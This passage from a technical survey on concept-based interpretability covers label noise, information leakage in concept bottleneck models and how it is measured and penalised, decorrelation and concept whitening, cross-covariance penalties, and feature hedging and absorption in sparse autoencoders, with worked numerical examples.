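| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The failures are visible only with the fixed rule, not with the trained output layer. Guessing would score about 3% under the fixed rule. Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts, but most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" can be right 85% of the time and still be useless. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best on that measure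 despite its 4% score, so the correlation alone is a poor guide.

The last row covers developers who borrow labels from another dataset. Concepts learned this way were 98% accurate on the images they came from. Developers can get a warning of poor transfer without any new labels by training a classifier to tell the borrowed images from their own. The more easily the classifier separated the two sets, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

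Random errors can still do harm, however. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels when training a standard bottleneck on the birds. With 10% of the labels flipped, task accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points. With 40% flipped, it fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, although concept accuracy only dropped from 96.5% to 85.4%. Most of the damage was in about 23% of the concepts, which tended to be the ones that mattered most for telling species apart. Even with every concept corrected to its true value, the model trained with 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, compared with 99.8% after clean training, because its output weights had shifted towards irrelevant concepts.

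The effect of label noise on the average label helps to reconcile the two results. If a share $\gamma$ of the labels is flipped, the average label is $1-\gamma$ where the concept is present and $\gamma$ where it is absent. The gap between them is 0.5 at 25% noise and 0.2 at 40%. Averaging can still recover the concept from a small gap, but requires more examples. Park and colleagues also trained a large image network on a few thousand photographs, and such a network can memorise individual wrong labels more easily than a single linear layer can.

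A small number of expert labels can greatly improve machine-made concepts. In their follow-up, Debole and colleagues used an image model only to place images in a vector space, and had experts label 340 of them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby labelled points and estimates its own uncertainty, then extended the labels to the other images. On photographs of skin lesions, the concept score (F1, which combines precision and recall) was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the three machine-labelled methods and 0.56 for an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images. Oikarinen and colleagues had advised against relying on CLIP for this kind of specialised material. On the birds, the best version reached 0.89, slightly above the 0.86 for a bottleneck trained with all the expert labels.

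## Checking whether a concept carries more than its name

A unit can agree with its labels on every test image and still carry information that its name does not describe. Suppose two bird species both have wing bars, and a unit called "wing bar" outputs 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for the other. Both values round to "present", so the unit is correct for both. But the output layer receives the unrounded values. If it multiplies them by 100 and subtracts 92.5, it gets −1.5 for the first species and 1.5 for the second, which is enough to tell them apart.

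Researchers call this surplus "information leakage". It makes the model's explanation misleading, because the model seems to tell the species apart by a mark they share. It also interferes with corrections. When a user confirms the wing bar by setting the unit to 1, the result rises to 7.5 for both species, and the model can no longer distinguish them.

Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two bottleneck models trained on computer-drawn shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concept loss as the other. Both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, the model with the heavier concept loss stayed fully accurate, but the other was right only about a third of the time because its output layer depended on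 something other than the concepts.

### The first evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee X-ray models of Koh and colleagues with only one concept at a time. One concept's true value predicts the severity of arthritis poorly, with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the knee grade, depending on the concept. A jointly trained model with a single unit had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, whichever concept the unit was named after, and using all ten units only reduced this to 0.42. Each single unit had apparently become a general score for severity.

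Sequential and independent models had errors close to those from the true values. But the sequential models did slightly better than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, so they may have leaked a little too. The team suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit, to see where in a photograph each bird concept came from. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That is a strong conclusion to draw from saliency maps, which they acknowledged may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. Another possible explanation is that all birds of a species share the same labels, so anything that reveals the species helps to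 predict leg colour. This would affect independent models as well, and their maps had the same fault.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that units can leak even when they are trained without the task. They removed all fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits and trained two units to detect "is a four" and "is a five". Every image was labeled "absent" for both, so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two activations with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

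This happens because these activations are soft, meaning they can take any value in a range. A soft activation depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it contains some information about the image's position relative to other images. A later network can use that information for an unrelated task.

The effect grows with the number of units. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even, once from the concepts' true yes/no values and once from the soft activations of units trained to detect the concepts.

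| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from soft activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Accuracy also rises in the yes/no column, because many random splits of the images, taken together, distinguish one image from another fairly well. Rounding the activations limits how much information each unit can carry, but a long list of concepts can still carry a lot that the names don't describe.

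### Why the training permits leakage

The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. This is the central argument of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025). A unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be read from it. The usual loss for a present concept is 0.09 at an activation of 0.91 and 0.06 at 0.94, so training does little to make the two activations equal.

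Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the surplus. For an image $x$ with output $y$, true concept values $c_j$ and activations $z_j$, training maximises the average of

$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

The term $\log q(y \mid z)$ is high when the layer predicts the output well, and the term with $\beta$ is high when each unit predicts its own concept well. Together they form the usual objective for joint training.

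The term with $\gamma$ is the information bottleneck. It compares two distributions for a unit's activation, one based on the image and one based only on the concept's true value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. In that case, someone who knows only that the bird has a wing bar can predict the activation as well as someone who has the photograph.

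The calculation is simpler than the formula suggests. Almudévar and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation, and set a target $t_j$ of 3 for a present concept and −3 for an absent one. Apart from a constant, the penalty for one unit is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation before the noise. On the raw scale, before the sigmoid, the wing bar activations of 0.91 and 0.94 are 2.31 and 2.75. Their penalties are 0.24 and 0.03, and both reach zero only when both activations equal 3, where they no longer distinguish the species. The noise also helps. Without it, the gap of 0.44 separates the two species perfectly. With it, the best possible guess from one activation is right only about 59% of the time if the species are equally common.

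A concept's activation can still carry some information beyond its name, because it can vary with how clearly an image shows the concept, and a later layer can use that variation. When it is unclear whether the concept is present, the squared penalty is smallest at the average of the two targets, weighted by their probabilities. With targets of 3 and −3, a concept that is 80% likely to be present gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8.

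### How well the penalty works

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some facts out of the concept list and checked whether the concept layer contained them anyway. They trained one small network to predict a withheld fact $N$ from the true concepts $C$, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the activations $Z$. Their measure is

$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)},$$

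where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the fact that the activations remove beyond what the concepts already explain.

In one set of drawings, the task was to name an object's shape, and the team withheld the colours of the floor and wall. They withheld 79 of 143 attributes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 15 of 27 groups of attributes for the birds. The hard model in the table rounds its concept predictions to 0 or 1 before computing the output.

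| Model | Drawings: leakage, task accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage, task accuracy | Birds: leakage, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1%, 100% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
| Hard bottleneck | 18.4%, 29.7% | 18.2%, 68.9% | 3.9%, 75.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5%, 100% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2%, 32.2% | 18.1%, 70.8% | 2.8%, 77.4% |
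| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0%, 30.1% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

The penalty almost eliminated the measured leakage on the drawings but had little effect on CIFAR-10. The drop on the birds is hard to judge because the figures varied by about one percentage point between runs. The hard model's leakage looks high because the team measured its activations before rounding, while its output layer receives only the rounded values. The strong penalty lowered concept accuracy on the birds only slightly, from 96.3% with the standard bottleneck to 95.8%.

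The weak penalty's result on the drawings shows a limit of the measure. Leakage about the colours was only 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The hard model's score suggests that the listed concepts support only about 30% accuracy, so the output layer must have received much more information than those concepts. The units may have carried the shape itself, which a test for floor and wall colours can miss.

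Standard bottlenecks also kept information that was useless for the task. On the drawings, their activations removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, while those of the minimal models removed none, even with the weak penalty.

### What the remedies cost

Two simpler remedies are rounding the activations and training the output layer independently. Rounding turns 0.91 and 0.94 into the same number, so information can leak only through a unit's mistakes. Independent training leaves the activations soft, but the output layer is trained on the true concept values, so it never learns that 0.94 indicates a particular species.

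In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested these remedies separately and together, with and without their own information penalty. The table gives task accuracy on the bird dataset and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

| Activations and training | Birds | Birds, with penalty | Animals | Animals, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.6% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
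| Soft, independent | 63.9% | 64.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 69.1% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

Without the penalty, rounding or independent training alone lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points on the birds and a little over two on the animals. Using both lowered it no further on the birds, but the drop on the animals grew to four points.

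Galliamov and colleagues penalize all the information that the concept layer holds about the image, including the concepts themselves, and rely on the other losses to preserve what the model needs. The penalty increased accuracy on the birds in all four cases and made little difference on the animals. This is consistent with the drops in accuracy that Almudévar and colleagues found, because they had deliberately withheld facts that the task needed, and accuracy that depends on leaked facts has to fall when the leakage stops. Galliamov and colleagues also report that leakage fell, which the higher accuracy alone would not show.

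### When concepts are missing

Unlabelled units can make up for an incomplete concept list, but they do not necessarily keep the missing information out of the named units. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on a task with three independent yes/no concepts, where the output was "yes" if at least two were present. They named only two of the concepts. Knowing those two determines the output half the time and leaves even odds otherwise, so a bottleneck that encodes only those two concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% because its two units also carried information about the third concept.

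An added unlabelled unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still carried information about it. The area under the ROC curve for predicting the missing concept from one named unit fell from 0.75 to about 0.69, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. Decorrelation, which pushes the correlation between units towards zero, also did not stop leakage in these tests, since uncorrelated units can still share information.

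*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are rarely complete. It proposes an extra loss that measures the task error when every named concept is set to its true value. This pushes the output layer to use the named units for the concepts and the remaining units for everything else.

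Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well. Its output layer also used the concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same units as in the independent model, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the model's overlap with the independent model fell to 2.0.

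This is good evidence that an unlabelled channel does not have to displace the named concepts. But the 500 other units account for most of the gain in accuracy, and a user still cannot see what they contribute to a prediction. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose penalising a model for relying on such a channel, so that developers can choose how much interpretability to give up.

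The extra loss is also limited to the case in which a user corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied what happens when users correct only some. An output layer can learn to use the unlabelled channel to compensate for a unit's usual mistakes. If a user then corrects the unit but leaves the channel unchanged, the model compensates for a mistake that is no longer there.

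Models were trained on 80 different selections of 50 bird concepts, and the concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model's loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty for every correction that increases the loss reduced this to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small. At the worst point in an order, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it.

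### Testing a single unit

A direct test compares how well a unit's activation and the concept's true value predict the model's final output. Using labelled images that the model has not seen, a developer trains one small classifier on the activation and another on the true value, then compares their accuracy on further images. Repeating the test with an unrelated concept in place of the final output shows whether the unit carries information about other concepts.

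Suppose there are four equally common species, two of which have wing bars. A classifier that receives only the true value of "wing bar" can narrow the choice to two species, so it is right at most 50% of the time. If the unit outputs 0.91 and 0.94 for the two species with wing bars and 0.05 and 0.08 for the other two, a classifier that receives the activation can be right every time.

Parisini and colleagues turn this gap into a score for each concept:

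$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat c_i$ is the activation, and $c_i$ is the true value. In the example, identifying a species takes two bits. The true value provides one of them and the activation provides both, so the score is 0.5.

| Result | Likely meaning |
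|---|---|
| The activation predicts about as well as the true value | No sign of leakage in this unit |
| The activation predicts better | Leakage, or real detail that the label omits |
| The activation predicts worse | The unit has learned its concept poorly |

If a concept's unit predicts another concept, its accuracy needs to be compared with how well the first concept's true value predicts the second. A "black wing" unit that predicts "black tail" may be working perfectly, because many birds have both.

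A positive gap may still reflect the named concept, because a yes/no label records less detail than the name covers. If one species has bolder wing bars, an activation of 0.94 instead of 0.91 may describe the wing bar itself. Covering the wing in the photographs can help to test this. If the activations still distinguish the species, the information comes from elsewhere in the picture.

Several units together may carry extra information that no single unit carries, so a small gap does not prove that a model's concepts carry only what their names describe. Debole and colleagues therefore compare classifiers trained on growing sets of predicted and true concepts. Some models also bypass their concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, the architecture with the lowest score (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck) predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts.

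The choice of classifier also affects the result. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) got the most reliable estimates from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. An older score, which trains a neural network for every pair of concepts, varied widely between repetitions when Parisini and colleagues tested it. The score was also well above zero for hard, independently trained models, which should not leak.

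A developer can test whether the output depends on information beyond the named concepts by replacing all the concept activations with their true values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this sharply lowered the accuracy of Label-free CBM but raised that of a hard bottleneck. For ordinary bottlenecks, Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a sure sign of leakage, but a rise does not rule it out.

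The true concept values can also help find the cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on them, starting with a linear one. If only the more flexible classifiers do well, the output layer is probably too simple. A linear layer cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two marks is present", so joint training may encode the answer in the concept units. If even the flexible classifiers do badly, the concept list lacks concepts that the task needs. Giving the concept loss more weight usually reduced leakage in their experiments but could not generally make up for either fault.

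## Making concepts distinct with decorrelation

A layer can detect every concept accurately and still fail to represent them separately. If the units for "airplane" and "sky" nearly always rise and fall together, it is hard to tell which of them an output depends on. Decorrelation addresses this problem. A separate problem occurs when the directions for the two concepts overlap, because adding "airplane" to a model's activations then also adds some "sky". Making the directions orthogonal (perpendicular) prevents this.

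### Uncorrelated activations and orthogonal directions

The covariance of two activations is the average, over many inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Because these quantities are computed over a set of inputs, correlation depends on the inputs as well as on the network. Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, regardless of the inputs.

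Two concepts can have orthogonal directions without having uncorrelated activations, and vice versa. If "airplane" has the direction (1, 0) and "sky" has (0, 1), the directions are orthogonal, but the activations still correlate in any collection of photographs where most airplanes are in the air. In the first section's example, "cat" and "happy" have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Their activations, computed with the read-out vectors that recover each concept exactly, are still uncorrelated if happiness is as common in photographs with cats as in those without.

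One formula connects the two targets. If two units read an activation vector with read-out vectors $b_i$ and $b_j$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = b_i^\top \Sigma\, b_j .$$

When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is the dot product of the two read-out vectors, so orthogonal read-outs give uncorrelated activations. For other $\Sigma$, the activations can be correlated even if the read-outs are orthogonal.

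Some kind of orthogonality is desirable because it keeps a change in one concept from affecting the prediction of another. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers models in which such effects never occur. In these models, the read-out for "cat" must be orthogonal to whatever change "happy" makes in the activations. The paper's setting also has each concept change the activations along its own read-out vector, so all the read-outs must be orthogonal to one another. Without that assumption, the requirement is weaker, and the read-out vectors for "cat" and "happy" meet it even though the two concepts' directions overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds this weaker condition into a sparse autoencoder by penalising overlap between one feature's encoder vector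 and another's decoder direction. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of features that the autoencoder never used.

### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a layer that meets both targets. It replaces batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and scales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 but does not remove correlations between units.

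The new layer works in two steps. Let the columns of $Z$ be the activation vectors for a batch of images, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The first step, whitening, computes

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

This makes the units uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1, but the units have no particular meaning yet. The second step relies on the fact that whitened activations stay white under any rotation. The layer looks for the rotation $Q$ whose axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ respond most strongly to example images of the $k$ named concepts:

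$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top \psi(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I,$$

where $X_j$ holds the $n_j$ examples of concept $j$. Training alternates between the network's main task and this search, updating the rotation once every 20 batches.

The concept examples can come from a different dataset from the main training data. Chen and colleagues used networks that classify photographs of places and took examples of concepts such as "person" and "bed" from MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They replaced one normalisation layer in each of four trained networks and trained the networks for one more pass over the data, with three concepts at a time. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

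In another test, the team used seven concepts and measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of images showing different concepts. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.) The average was about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 in a network with whitening. It was also about 0.74 in a third network, which learned the same concepts through an ordinary classification loss, so learning to detect the concepts did little to separate them.

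The drop to 0.05 overstates the improvement. Whitening spreads the variation evenly over all directions, which tends to make any two images less similar, even two images of the same concept. Chen and colleagues therefore also divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. That ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Dividing 0.05 by 0.35 gives a similarity of only about 0.14 between images of the same concept after whitening.

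A whitened axis also doesn't always detect the concept it is named after. In the second layer of one network, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. In the sixteenth layer, they all showed airplanes. But a picture of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis in later layers than in earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes.

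### Concepts that occur together

Suppose that "airplane" and "sky" are each present in half of all photographs and that both are present in 40%. With 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", the covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Each concept has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.15}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.6 .$$

If two concepts correlate at 0.6, perfect detectors for them would too. Any method that brings the detectors' correlation to zero must make at least one of them less accurate.

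To see what goes wrong, rescale both concepts so that "present" is 1 and "absent" is −1, which gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The whitened units that stay closest to the originals are then

$$\text{airplane}' = 1.19\,\text{airplane} - 0.40\,\text{sky}, \qquad \text{sky}' = 1.19\,\text{sky} - 0.40\,\text{airplane}.$$

| Photograph | Share of photographs | Perfect detectors: airplane, sky | Whitened units: airplane, sky |
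|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in the sky | 40% | 1, 1 | 0.79, 0.79 |
| Airplane in a hangar | 10% | 1, −1 | 1.58, −1.58 |
| Sky without an airplane | 10% | −1, 1 | −1.58, 1.58 |
| Neither | 40% | −1, −1 | −0.79, −0.79 |

The whitened units are uncorrelated, and each still has the right sign. But the "airplane" unit is twice as active for an airplane in a hangar as for one in the sky, so its strength reveals whether the photograph contains any sky. Decorrelation caused this leakage. A different rotation would not help, because each whitened unit correlates with its own concept at 0.95, and no pair of uncorrelated units can have a higher average correlation with the two concepts. If the concepts occurred together in 49% of photographs, the best possible average would be 0.80.

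Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as these. They suggest sorting concepts into general topics and decorrelating only the topics, so that "airplane" and "sky" could share a topic and remain correlated. Someone would have to choose the topics, and they leave the approach for future work.

Another option is to model the correlations instead of removing them. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Vandenhirtz and colleagues predict the raw scores of all concepts jointly, as a multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix describes how the scores vary together, and the model uses it when a user corrects a concept. If a user changes the score of concept 1 from its predicted mean $\mu_1$ to $s_1$, the expected score of concept 2 becomes

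$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}(s_1 - \mu_1).$$

If the scores for "sky" and "airplane" each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, raising the "sky" score by 2 also raises the "airplane" score by 1.2. One correction can therefore fix several related mistakes, which saves effort in a model with many concepts. In unusual cases, though, a correction can introduce a mistake. For example, when a user marks "sky" as absent in a photograph of a hangar, the model also lowers its "airplane" score, even though that score may have been right.

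### Orthogonality losses

Whitening imposes an exact constraint. Many other methods add a penalty to the training loss, which lets developers trade separation against accuracy.

The most direct kind penalises overlap between concept directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies it to finished networks, in which researchers find a direction for each named concept by training a simple classifier on the activations. If the rows of $C$ are these directions, the penalty is

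$$\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of all squared entries. For two directions of length 1 that overlap by 0.6, it comes to 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. With too much weight on the penalty, the paper warns, training will probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer point towards their concepts.

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) applies a similar idea while training a concept bottleneck. Its loss pushes the internal representations of different concepts towards right angles and draws together those of the same concept.

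In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) put a concept layer inside models that generate images, with an unlabelled channel for whatever the named concepts leave out. Their loss is instead meant to stop this channel from learning its own version of a named concept such as "smiling".

In their layer, each concept has two vectors, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent". The layer mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat c_i$ of the concept:

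$$w_i = \hat c_i w_i^+ + (1 - \hat c_i) w_i^- .$$

A further vector, $w_{k+1}$, holds the unlabelled information. For each input, the orthogonality loss is the average size of the cosine similarity between this vector and the $k$ named ones:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\cos(w_i, w_{k+1})\big| .$$

The loss leaves the named concepts free to overlap with one another, so it avoids the problem with "airplane" and "sky".

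To test control over the output, the team generated images in which a separate classifier did not detect a concept, switched the concept on in the model, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. For one type of image generator, the orthogonality loss helped, but even the full method succeeded only 25.6% of the time. The rate was 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the unlabelled channel, and 11.0% without the loss on the concept labels.

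*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reuses the loss in models that generate proteins. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues extended the split between known and unlabelled concepts to language models of up to eight billion parameters. They found that the two parts separated more cleanly as training compute grew.

But the orthogonality loss can be zero even when the unlabelled vector contains a complete copy of a named concept. Let $s$ be the strength of a smile, and suppose the named vector is $(s, 0)$ and the unlabelled vector is $(0, s)$. Their cosine similarity is zero for every face with a smile, so the loss is zero. Yet the two nonzero entries are always equal, so a later layer can recover $s$ from either vector.

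### The cross-covariance penalty

Comparing activations across inputs reveals such a copy. Let each row of $A$ hold the activations of the named units for one input, let each row of $B$ hold those of the unlabelled units, and let $A_c$ and $B_c$ be the same matrices after subtracting each column's mean. For $n$ inputs, the cross-covariance penalty is

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n-1} A_c^\top B_c \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

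Each entry of the matrix is the covariance between one named and one unlabelled unit, and the penalty is the sum of the squared entries. In the smile example, the covariance between the two copies equals the variance of $s$, so the penalty is positive. Correlations within either group do not add to the penalty.

This penalty is a special case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence between two sets of variables. HSIC starts from kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. If $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of inputs according to the named units, and $L$ holds those according to the unlabelled units, a standard estimate is

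$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and multiplying by $H$ subtracts the means. The linear kernel measures similarity by the dot product, so $K = AA^\top$ and $L = BB^\top$. Substituting these gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top H BB^\top H) = \lVert A^\top H B\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A_c^\top B_c\rVert_F^2 ,$$

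which, after the division by $(n-1)^2$, is the cross-covariance penalty. The linear version is cheap because it needs one number for every pair of units, while most other kernels need one for every pair of inputs.

The drawback is that the linear kernel detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose that a named unit for the sentiment of a text is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive, with each equally common. An unlabelled unit holds the square of that value, so it is 1 for any emotional text and 0 for a neutral one. The products of the two activations are −1, 0 and 1, which average zero. The mean sentiment is also zero, so the covariance is

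$$\frac{-1 + 0 + 1}{3} - 0 \times \frac{2}{3} = 0 .$$

The penalty is zero even though the first unit completely determines the second. A later layer with a ReLU can exploit this relationship. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would detect the relationship because, with this kernel and enough data, HSIC reaches zero only if the two groups are independent.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Halving them all divides the penalty by 16, so a network can reduce it by shrinking its activations without changing their correlations. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation prevents this. Small batches also inflate the penalty, because unrelated units correlate slightly by chance. For 1,000 named and 1,000 unlabelled units, all independent with variance 1, a batch of 1,000 inputs gives an average penalty of about 1,000, although the true value is zero.

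### Correlated concepts in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no labels to keep their features apart, and correlated concepts can merge if the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. They began by studying it in an SAE with a single feature, trained on artificial activations with two orthogonal concept directions. The first concept was present 25% of the time. Ideally, the single feature would represent that concept and ignore the other.

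| Relation between the concepts | Second concept present when the first is present, absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20%, 20% | The first concept |
| Second occurs only with the first | 20%, 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20%, 10% | The same mixture, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10%, 20% | The first minus some of the second |

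A stronger sparsity penalty did not help in the second and fourth cases, because the mixture does not make the feature active more often. In the two cases with only a positive or negative correlation, an SAE with two features learned both concepts correctly.

Hedging happens because mixing concepts in one feature gives a better reconstruction. In another of the team's examples, the first concept occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%. A feature that represents only the first concept has an average squared error of 0.1, because it misses the second concept every time it occurs. For an SAE that uses the same direction to encode and decode, the best direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which cuts the error to 0.07. This direction adds a small error when the first concept occurs alone but greatly reduces the error when both occur.

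To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same text. If the old features had absorbed parts of concepts that lacked their own feature, training with the new features should remove those parts. They therefore measured how far the old features' directions had shifted along those of the new features, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features or fewer, but the larger dictionaries still showed some. In one case, a new feature responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

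A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. In absorption, a specific feature represents part of what a general feature should represent. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for "short" also covers the initial letter. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) explains why sparsity encourages this. If two orthogonal features have activations of 3 and 4, the usual sparsity penalty is 7. A single feature pointing along their sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so its penalty is 5. Top-k selection has a similar effect because the merged feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

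Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the input on their own, then requiring successively larger groups to do the same. But the first group is in effect a small SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption and hedging push a general feature in opposite directions. In an artificial example with one general and three specific concepts, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the small group's loss had a weight of 0.25. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group's loss three quarters of the weight of the next larger group's improved several measures but didn't eliminate either problem.

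### Penalising overlap between features

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added an orthogonality penalty to SAE training. They mainly wanted to reduce absorption and composition. In composition, the SAE learns one feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square". If the "red" and "square" directions are orthogonal, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a penalty on overlap should discourage it.

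Comparing all pairs is expensive, because 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs. At each step, OrtSAE therefore divides the features at random into groups of 8,192 and looks for each feature's closest neighbour within its group. For $m$ features with directions $d_i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \neq i,\ j \in G(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2 ,$$

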